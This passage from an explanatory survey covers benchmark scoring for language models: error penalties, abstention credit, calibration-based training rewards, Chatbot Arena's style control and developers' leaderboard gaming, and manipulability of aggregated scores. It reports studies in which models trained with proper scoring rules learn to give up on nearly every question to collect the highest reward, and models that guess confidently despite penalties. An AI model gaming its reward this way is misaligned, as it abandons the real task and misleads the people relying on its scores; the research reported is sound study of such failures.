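Finally, benchmarks would have to report how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an error as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 70% of the time but always gives 95% confidence scores 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 scored by a model that is right half the time and always gives 50%. The measure covers only the questions a model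 answered, which makes it hard to compare a model that answers almost every question with one that answers a quarter of them.

Both proposals suit questions with one short answer. A model writing a biography with 40 claims can leave out a doubtful date, hedge or ask the user for more information, and none of these fits the three categories of correct, wrong and abstained. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" but prefer it to grading answers only as right or wrong.

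*The Missing "I Don't Know"* also considers whether benchmarks need to change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved their models' abstention through training in honesty, even though the main benchmarks gave no credit for it. But the paper also cites a study of two pairs of models in which training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. As a test of its position, the paper proposes that new scoring rules would be unnecessary if training alone brought errors below 10% on a benchmark of unanswerable questions.

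The two proposals differ over how to begin. Kalai and colleagues want to change the main scores because developers can ignore a side test. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* proposes first publishing the new measures beside accuracy, showing that they change the rankings, and only then making them the main score. This would keep results comparable with those from earlier years during the transition. But the paper notes that HELM and other projects have reported such measures for years without changing what leaderboards reward.

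## How language models respond when wrong answers cost points

A benchmark can state a penalty for wrong answers in the question and leave an already trained model to adjust its answers, or a developer can train a model on the penalised score. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the size of a stated penalty usually made little difference to how models answered, while training on a penalty had a large effect.

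### Telling a finished model the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and could abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and two harder tests, MedQA in medicine and GPQA in science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose.

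A model that answers every question and gets 90% right averages 0.8 points per question if each wrong answer loses 1 point (L = 1), but −9.1 if it loses 100 (L = 100). At the higher penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 99%. If the model cannot tell which of its answers meet that threshold, it should abstain from every question. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, showed no advantage and were sometimes among the least responsive to the penalty.

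It is unclear from these results whether the models ignored the penalty or were so overconfident that nearly every answer seemed safe. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA did mostly abstain more as the penalty rose. Newer models may respond better to penalties, but the difference may also be due to SimpleQA's questions, which are much harder than school mathematics, so models are more often uncertain of their answers.

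### Credit for "I don't know"

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied both the penalty for a wrong answer and the credit for abstaining. Their main tests gave GPT-5 mini 14,267 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Each prompt stated the points, asked for a confidence figure and let the model say "I don't know". After abstaining, the model still had to give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

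If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs L and an abstention earns a, answering pays when

p > (L + a) / (1 + L).

The table compares this break-even probability with what the model did.

| Points for a wrong answer | Points for "I don't know" | Break-even probability | Questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not mentioned | 0% | 87.8% | 49.6% |
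| −1 | Not mentioned | 50% | 84.8% | 48.6% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 44.9% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 40.0% |

The model abstained more often when abstaining earned 0.2 points and wrong answers lost nothing than when wrong answers lost one point and abstaining earned nothing, although the second rule called for much more caution. Raising the credit for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 made little further difference. The model responded to the offer of credit rather than to how much caution the scoring rewarded.

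At more extreme values, GPT-5 mini still responded more to the credit for abstaining than to the penalty for wrong answers. With a credit of 0.4 points and a penalty of 1, it abstained on 48% of the questions that its best guess would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 increases the probability of being right needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%, but the model abstained on almost the same share of these questions, 47%. Raising the credit to 40 instead increased the share to 78%. Even then, the model answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right, although each abstention would have earned 40 times as much as a correct answer.

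The model chose its abstentions well. When a wrong answer lost 1 point and an abstention earned 0.4, it abstained on only 10% of the questions it would have answered correctly. But it abstained far too rarely, averaging 0.24 points per question when a program that always abstained would have earned 0.40.

Parts of the prompt unrelated to points also had large effects. Adding five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, reduced the share of questions answered from 69% to 56%. When Zong and colleagues kept the principles but stopped asking for a confidence figure, the share fell to 25%, and the model withheld many more correct answers. Credit for abstaining had a smaller effect on GPT-4o mini, an older model. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, adding a 0.4-point credit for abstaining reduced the share it answered from 68% to 62%.

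### Permission to abstain and the stated threshold

Offering credit may work mainly by telling the model that abstaining is acceptable. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the effects of permission and the threshold separately. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models and 500 short factual questions. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording, in which abstaining earns t points at a threshold of t, so a higher threshold also means more credit for abstaining. Some prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

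| Prompt | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a large effect at every threshold, but raising the threshold had almost none. The models abstained just as often at the 50% threshold as at 75%, so their 91% abstention rate at 75% doesn't show that they were following the rule. Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, which could have hidden a response to the higher threshold. But four other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the added line, and raising the threshold increased that by at most 3.4 percentage points.

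The added line both allows the model to abstain and restricts the form of its reply. Moon tested each part separately at the 75% threshold. A request for brevity lowered abstention to 9%, while a sentence permitting abstention without mentioning a threshold raised it to 55%. Permission therefore seems to be the important part. This fits the GPT-5 mini results, which Moon reads as evidence that the existence of a reward for abstaining matters more than its size.

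The models were also inconsistent. A model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one. Without the added line, models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and the least consistent model did it on 40%.

Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain these results. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If that probability is 70%, a model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained the numbers but no question. Some models relied partly on their own estimate instead of the stated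 probability, so the test does not completely separate failure to apply the rule from poor self-knowledge.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when given the probability. But raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers, so their ability to compare two numbers did not carry over to real questions. With an error penalty of L = 3 and without the added line, all 12 smaller versions scored between −1.08 and −0.23 points per question. OLMo 2 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored +0.33.

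All these models were told the scoring rule. The retrieval products that *Why RAGs Hallucinate* graded in August 2026 were not told the rule they were graded by, so their scores cannot show how they would respond to a penalty for wrong answers.

### Training on a penalised score

Developers often train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times and usually earns one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so abstaining never scores higher than guessing.

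Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for an error, and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with L set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They used 80,000 logic puzzles for training and 10,000 for testing. In each puzzle, every person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who does which.

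The copy trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The copies trained with penalties of 1 to 5 got less than 2% wrong. They abstained on only 5–10% of the easy puzzles but on 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to abstain mainly on the puzzles they were likely to get wrong. All the copies were allowed to abstain and had nearly the same training settings, so the penalty is the likely cause of the difference.

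With L = 10, the model became too cautious for a time, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still abstained on nearly all the hard ones. With L = 20, it stopped answering altogether. At that penalty, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of success is above 95%, which a model early in training may rarely reach. Once the model always abstains, every reward is zero, and training can no longer favour good answers over bad ones. Moon cites another study, by Che and colleagues, in which a model trained with an option to abstain also stopped answering.

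Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives their results for three of the five penalties and the average points per hundred problems calculated from those results.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
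| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Training with a one-point penalty removed almost half the errors and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. A developer competing on accuracy would still prefer the copy trained without a penalty, but would give up little accuracy by choosing the more cautious one. The developer would give up much more with L = 10, where the model abstained on 34% of the problems. Mohamadi and colleagues chose which saved copy to report by its reward on the same 2,538 problems, so each result may be slightly too favourable.

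The training reward in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) is equivalent to L = 5.7, which falls between two of the penalties that Mohamadi and colleagues used. The paper's caution about models that misjudge their own chances of being right also applies to these results. In the logic puzzles, the model could use the difference between easy and hard problems to judge its chances, but that difference may be less clear in other tasks.

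### When giving up earned the highest reward

Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence and reward it for stating that confidence accurately. Statisticians score forecasts with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best average score for reporting the true probability. If c is the stated confidence, the Brier rule gives −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. The logarithmic rule gives ln c and ln(1 − c), respectively. The best possible score under both rules is zero.

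Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), using each of these rules to reward the content of its answers. On four sets of mathematics and reading questions, its accuracy fell to 0.01% or less, but its calibration error was only about half a percentage point. Training for accuracy alone produced 42–67% accuracy and a calibration error of 32–57 points.

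By the end of training, the model had learned to abstain, giving responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The marking program counted "Unknown" as wrong, so a confidence of 0 was exactly right. Tan and colleagues measured this behaviour more fully in another model, Qwen 3 (4B), using two other language models to classify its responses. After training with the logarithmic rule, Qwen 3 abstained on 95% or 98% of the reading questions, depending on the classifier, and on about 99% of the mathematics questions.

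Training had produced almost exactly the model that Kalai and colleagues imagined when they rejected calibration error as a measure of hallucination.

The reason is that a proper scoring rule rewards certainty as well as honesty. A model with a chance p of being right that honestly states this as its confidence earns, under the Brier rule, an average of

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p).

This is negative unless p is 0 or 1. A model can easily guarantee that its answer is wrong, but usually not that it is right. Proper scoring rules assume that forecasters cannot influence the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather, but a model chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting.

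Adding one point for a correct answer solves the problem. The average reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with the chance of being right, so the model always gains by trying. However, the bonus must be large enough relative to the penalties. If the Brier penalties are doubled, the average reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The table compares honest attempts with giving up.

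| Chance of being right | Brier rule alone | Brier rule plus 1 for a correct answer | Doubled Brier rule plus 1 for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Model gives up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results largely followed these calculations. The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on three of the question sets. Two of them, BigMath and DeepMath, contain mathematics problems. The third contains reading questions, for which Tan and colleagues removed some of the source texts at random so the model could not always find the answer.

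| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 42.0% |
| Brier or logarithmic rule alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier rule plus 1 for a correct answer | 66.8% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Doubled Brier rule plus 1 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| Logarithmic rule plus 1 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Logarithmic rule at about a fifth of its size, plus 1 | 66.6% | 43.3% | 41.9% |

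When trained with the doubled Brier rule, the model gave up on only some questions. Its accuracy on reading questions that came with all the relevant texts was 53%, compared with 63% after training for accuracy. When none of the relevant texts were provided, its accuracy was 10% instead of 21%. A developer could easily miss this if the model was also improving on easier questions.

Qwen 2.5 (3B) may have collapsed completely on DeepMath because it initially got only 16% of the problems right, which made giving up rewarding from the start. Qwen 3 (4B) started at 33% and reached 79% under the same logarithmic rule plus one point. Whether a flawed reward causes a collapse can therefore depend on the model's initial ability.

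Adding one point for a correct answer to the Brier rule avoided the collapse and kept calibration error between 2 and 12 points for Qwen 2.5 (3B). Tan and colleagues also tested a family of similar rules that, in theory, never make giving up worthwhile. Most kept accuracy close to that of accuracy-only training, but one reached only 26% on DeepMath, so a sound incentive does not guarantee that training will go well.

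With the better rule, the model also continued to abstain nearly as often as it had before training. Qwen 3 (4B) initially abstained on 27% of the reading questions that had all their relevant texts removed. It abstained on 6% of them after training for accuracy alone, and on 25% after training with the Brier rule plus one point. The better rule gave up two percentage points of accuracy over all the reading questions. These results support the claim by Kalai and colleagues that rewarding only accuracy teaches models to guess, at least when accuracy is the training reward.

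Scoring a model's stated confidence can be equivalent to penalising its errors at many confidence thresholds at once. Suppose a marker scores each response under every threshold t, counting it as an answer if the stated confidence is above t and as an abstention otherwise. Tan and colleagues prove that, under a weighted average of these scores, a model never gains by giving up on purpose. With weights of 2(1 − t), that average equals the Brier rule plus one point for a correct answer.

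### New penalties, questions and wording

Training changed how often models abstained far more reliably than stating a penalty did, but what they learned was partly specific to their training conditions. In the logic puzzles, each copy generally did best when marked with a penalty close to the one used to train it. When marked with L = 20, the copy trained without a penalty averaged −2.36 points per puzzle, while the copy trained with L = 10 averaged +0.56. On MATH, the copy trained with the same penalty used for marking came first at three of the five penalties. At the other two, copies trained with nearby penalties were close behind it or ahead of it. A small mismatch between the training and marking penalties therefore reduces scores only slightly.

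To do well on a benchmark that states different penalties, a single model must adjust to each one. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the stated penalty at random between 0 and 10. The model became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the copies trained for a single penalty.

Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B the same skill using examples of correct decisions instead of rewards. After training on thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a new threshold at which it should have answered more. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should have: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It also scored above zero at two thresholds it had not seen, 40% and 60%, but at 75% it did no better than if it had abstained from every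 question. This was a single training run with 50% more examples than the first, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason for the improvement.

The training stopped working when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question. The first version went from answering 1% of questions at the 75% threshold to at least 93%, and the second version also went back to answering 93%. Users often ask for short replies, so a model could abstain properly on a benchmark and still guess in ordinary use. The effect of the training also varied between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on two thresholds raised the score at the new 75% threshold from −0.05 to +0.09 points per question.

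There is less evidence on how models behave on subjects they weren't trained on. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on one set of medical questions and found the same trade-off between errors and abstentions on another, MedQA. This is encouraging, but the two sets are similar. Tan and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of questions it was trained on.

A developer could instead use a separate program to decide whether to release an answer. In Moon's version, the model answers and then estimates the probability that its answer is true. The program corrects this estimate using questions with known answers, and releases the answer only if the corrected estimate is above the threshold. A stricter threshold can therefore never lead to more answers. The program released 46%, 17% and 4% of answers at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. But the correction did not always work on other kinds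 of questions. When Moon based it on general trivia and applied it to PopQA, the program released 29% of answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had released none.

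## Chatbot Arena: a changed formula on a leaderboard developers targeted

Training on a penalised score changes how a model answers, but developers must first choose to do it. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, offers some evidence on whether a public ranking influences that choice. Developers were already using the leaderboard to tune and choose models when its operators changed the formula to stop rewarding long and heavily formatted answers.

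### How votes become a ranking

Anyone can type a question on the Arena's website. Two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie before learning the models' names. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the project in 2023. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, described it when it had collected more than 240,000 votes. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and has since shortened its name to Arena.

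The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which AI model i has a strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). The operators find the strengths that best fit the votes, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. They convert the strengths to a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

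Nobody checks whether the answers are true. A confident error lowers a model's score only if the visitor notices it, while "I don't know" has to win votes against the other model's answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a bias towards style over factual accuracy.

### How developers used the Arena

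*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model under disguised names and publish only the best one's score. From January to March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the Arena.

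Testing many versions helps a developer find the one that voters like best. It also favours versions that got lucky, because the highest of several uncertain scores is usually too high. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

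The identical copies' scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. But if a developer tested 27 identical copies with that margin of error, the highest score would be about 20 points above the true value on average.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from luck lower, at about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and says that this gain shrinks as people vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide to the size of the gain, because they report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the simulated versions differed.

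LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that a policy published in March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as the system had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs, and suspect that only some developers knew they could run several at once.

This dispute is mainly about whether the ranking is fair. The two sides largely agree that developers use the Arena to choose between versions. The operators say in their note that helping developers do this is part of a benchmark's job, and LMArena counts more than 300 pre-release evaluations of models in *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025). However, Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not check whether Meta or Google released the version that scored highest.

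Llama 4 provides clearer evidence of targeting. In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. Meta had optimised this version for conversation, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, and released a different one for others to use. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened their policy.

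Willison criticises the operators' reply to Singh and colleagues for not addressing the incentive to submit many versions and publish the best. The operators did address lucky scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 they have marked the score of a model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. Readers can therefore see which scores are preliminary, but a developer can still choose which version to release.

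### Training on the Arena's questions

Developers can also use the Arena's questions as training data. A company that serves its own model to the Arena sees every question the model receives, and some questions recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

They estimated the benefit by training three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, 500 difficult questions taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, an older test of general knowledge.

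| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. All three copies received the same amount of training, so the choice of data is the likely cause. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had already noted that rankings on the two have a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data, which could learn to score well with GPT-4o without pleasing people to the same extent.

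The experiment shows that a developer could gain from such training, but it doesn't show whether any developer did it. When LMArena raised $100 million in 2025, an investor said its data had become indispensable to leading labs' efforts to improve their products, though investors have an interest in saying so.

### Removing the reward for length and formatting

By 2024 some rankings looked wrong to experienced users. For example, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above Claude 3 Opus, a much larger one. In August LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Arena, published *Does style matter?* (2024), which traced part of the problem to voters' preference for long answers with headings, bold text and lists. It introduced a second ranking with style control, which estimates how much these features affect votes and removes that effect from each model's score.

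The original method fits the votes using only the two models' strengths. Style control adds four terms to the same regression:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here β is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale. Each z measures how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each γ is the estimated effect of that difference on the vote. The length difference is

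(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then rescales so that the effects of different features are comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answer was one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, so an extra unit of any of these would raise the chance of winning from 50% to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

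The table shows the overall ranks of six models in August 2024. Models whose scores were too close to separate shared a rank.

| Model | Original | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
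| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4o-mini, and Grok-2-mini fell 12 places. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change. On a subset of harder questions, Llama rose from fourth to third and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. The votes and models were the same, so the formula caused all of these changes.

LMSYS acknowledges that the method may overcorrect, since a longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning. The regression estimates a separate strength for each model, so its estimate of the effect of length depends largely on how the same model does with longer and shorter answers. This keeps generally good models that write long answers from inflating the estimate, but a model's longer answers may also be its more complete ones. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the effect of length from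 that of quality.

### What style control rewards

Suppose a developer makes a model's answers longer without improving them. The model wins more votes, but if voters respond to the extra length in the usual way, style control subtracts the effect of that length and the score stays the same. Making the answers shorter does not raise the score either. Style control thus resembles the correction for guessing in exams, which removes the gain from guessing without rewarding students who refrain. At most, it should stop developers from lengthening answers to climb the ranking. A formula meant to shorten answers would have to subtract more than the extra length gains in votes.

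The correction also covers only the features in the regression. Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that by April 2025 recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and they extended the method to emojis and the emotional tone of answers. Developers may have moved towards styles that the first correction missed. But models could have become more expressive for other reasons, such as training on ratings from people who enjoy a friendly tone.

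Style control was at first an alternative to the main ranking, which limited its effect on developers. It seems to have become the default by August 2025, though the exact date is unclear. That month Arena announced that the leaderboard for models with web search would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking while the operators studied how style affected votes there, which implies that other leaderboards defaulted to style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* labels style control the default view of the text leaderboard in October 2026.

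### Whether answers became shorter or plainer

No available study isolates the effect of style control on the models that developers released. The indirect evidence is limited and mixed.

Voters' style preferences do not seem to have changed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, describes the estimated effects of style as fairly stable over time. Developers therefore still had a reason to optimise for those preferences if they cared about the ranking without style control, or if their customers had similar ones. Meta's customised version of Llama 4 Maverick appeared eight months after LMSYS introduced style control, so the new ranking had not ended attempts to please Arena voters.

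In March 2025, however, OpenAI advertised an update to GPT-4o as using fewer emojis, and the model then ranked second on the Arena, as Willison noted at the time. OpenAI may simply have been responding to users who disliked emojis. A single update cannot show that the scoring formula caused the change, especially as the first version of style control did not cover emojis.

Researchers could look for an effect in the Arena's data. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025 include counts of each answer's length and formatting. With similar data from before August 2024, researchers could check whether answers from each developer's successive models stopped getting longer after the formula changed, or after style control became the default.

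Such a study would again lack a good control group. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking, launched in September 2025, that also adjusts for style. Developers adopted step-by-step reasoning during this period, which could have changed the length of answers regardless of the new formula. Finding no effect early on would not rule out a later effect, given how long basketball teams took to respond to the three-point line.

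Arena says it added terms to its regression in May 2026 to correct for two more biases. Some voters favoured the answer on the left, and some favoured a model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out tasks, opened in June 2026 with more serious faults. Its steerability score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. In September the operators began to score every turn they could judge, so avoiding a mistake now counts. The score for using the command line had a similar fault, because it measured how quickly a model recovered from errors and ignored sessions without any. In October the operators replaced it with the number of failures per command.

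Both corrections came within about four months of the launch, and many models' positions on the command-line score shifted. As with style control, the immediate changes in rank show what the old formula rewarded, but they are not evidence that developers have changed how they build models.

### How combining tests changes what is worth targeting

The Arena ranks models by one kind of vote, but many leaderboards combine the results of several tests. How they combine those results affects how much a developer can gain by concentrating on a few tests.

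The simplest method is the arithmetic mean of the scores. If a model improves from 50% to 80% on one of ten tests, its mean rises by three points, regardless of how other models did on that test. The main alternative here is the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged across the tests. Under this method, the size of the same improvement matters only insofar as it moves the model past others. If the model passes four of 20 rivals on that test, its mean win rate rises by two percentage points. Once it ranks first on a test, raising its score there doesn't increase its mean win rate.

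In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would need to include in a model's training data to put the model in first place. They used HELM's results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BBH, a set of reasoning problems. They assumed that training on a test raises the model's score on that test to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged.

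| | Arithmetic mean | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects needed by the median model | 16 of 57 | 44.5 of 57 |
| Models that could be first on MMLU with five subjects or fewer | 14% | 5% |
| BBH tasks needed by the median model | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Models that could be first on BBH with five tasks or fewer | 0.98% | 0.49% |

The rows for five tests or fewer are more relevant to developers who are already near the top. With 22 models on MMLU, the 14% under the mean is three models, and the 5% under the mean win rate is one. Both counts include the model already in first place, which needs no extra training. Two other models could therefore have taken the lead under the mean by training on five subjects or fewer, but none could have under the mean win rate.

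Cheating is also easier to plan under the arithmetic mean. The developer ranks the tests by how much the model could gain on each and works down the list until the gap is closed. Under the mean win rate, the best choice of tests depends on every rival's results on every test. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding this choice is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimisation software solved the problem for both of these leaderboards.

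Training on leaked questions is less effective in practice than the calculation assumes, and may lower scores on other tests. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing the two methods, but not for estimating how many tests a developer would need. The calculation also assumes deliberate cheating, but a developer that honestly improved a model's weakest subjects would benefit from the arithmetic mean in the same way, which may be what the benchmark's designer wants.

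The mean win rate has a different weakness, because it depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose model X beats Y on one test and Y beats X on another, so each has a mean win rate of 50%. If a third model, Z, finishes between them on the first test and below both on the second, X's mean win rate rises to 75% and Y's stays at 50%, although neither model has changed. A developer could in principle exploit this by submitting an extra model like Z to help its main one.

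HELM originally used the mean win rate because its tests had different kinds of scores, which are hard to average. In 2025 its maintainers switched to mean scores for the Capabilities leaderboard. According to Gordienko and colleagues, the maintainers explained that the mean win rate depended on the set of models and that small differences in test scores could affect it too much. By Gordienko and colleagues' measure, the new method is easier to manipulate, but they do not examine whether any developer responded to the change.

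How much an error penalty on one test would matter also depends on how the tests are combined. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini under binary grading, but 51.4 points lower with a one-point penalty for wrong answers. If SimpleQA were one of ten tests in an arithmetic mean, the penalty would turn o4-mini's advantage of about half a point into a disadvantage of about five. That disadvantage would be half as large if net scores, which run from −100 to 100, were rescaled to the 0 to 100 range used for accuracy. Under the mean win rate, the penalty would affect the result only by changing the two models' ranks on SimpleQA, however large the gap between their scores.

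## The Artificial Analysis index: counting wrong answers since 2026

In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and ranks them on a composite index, began to count wrong answers to factual questions against a model's overall score. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes the company's rankings as closely watched by developers and corporate buyers. The change is the closest thing to a real trial of the proposal that *Nature* published, although Artificial Analysis added a new test instead of changing how existing ones are marked. Avoiding errors has also never counted for more than 6.25% of the index.

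### The test and its three measures

The new test, AA-Omniscience, dates from November 2025. It has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. Models must answer from memory, without web search.

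One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is wrong. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source counts as an abstention. Another language model marks the answers.

The prompt asks the model to make clear when it does not know the answer, adding that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This permits abstention and ranks it above an error, but the prompt does not state how either is scored, so it falls short of an open rubric. Moon's experiments suggest that permission to abstain matters most.

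Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. The table shows how it would do on the three measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 25 / (25 + 25) | 50% |
| Net score | 50 − 25 | 25 |

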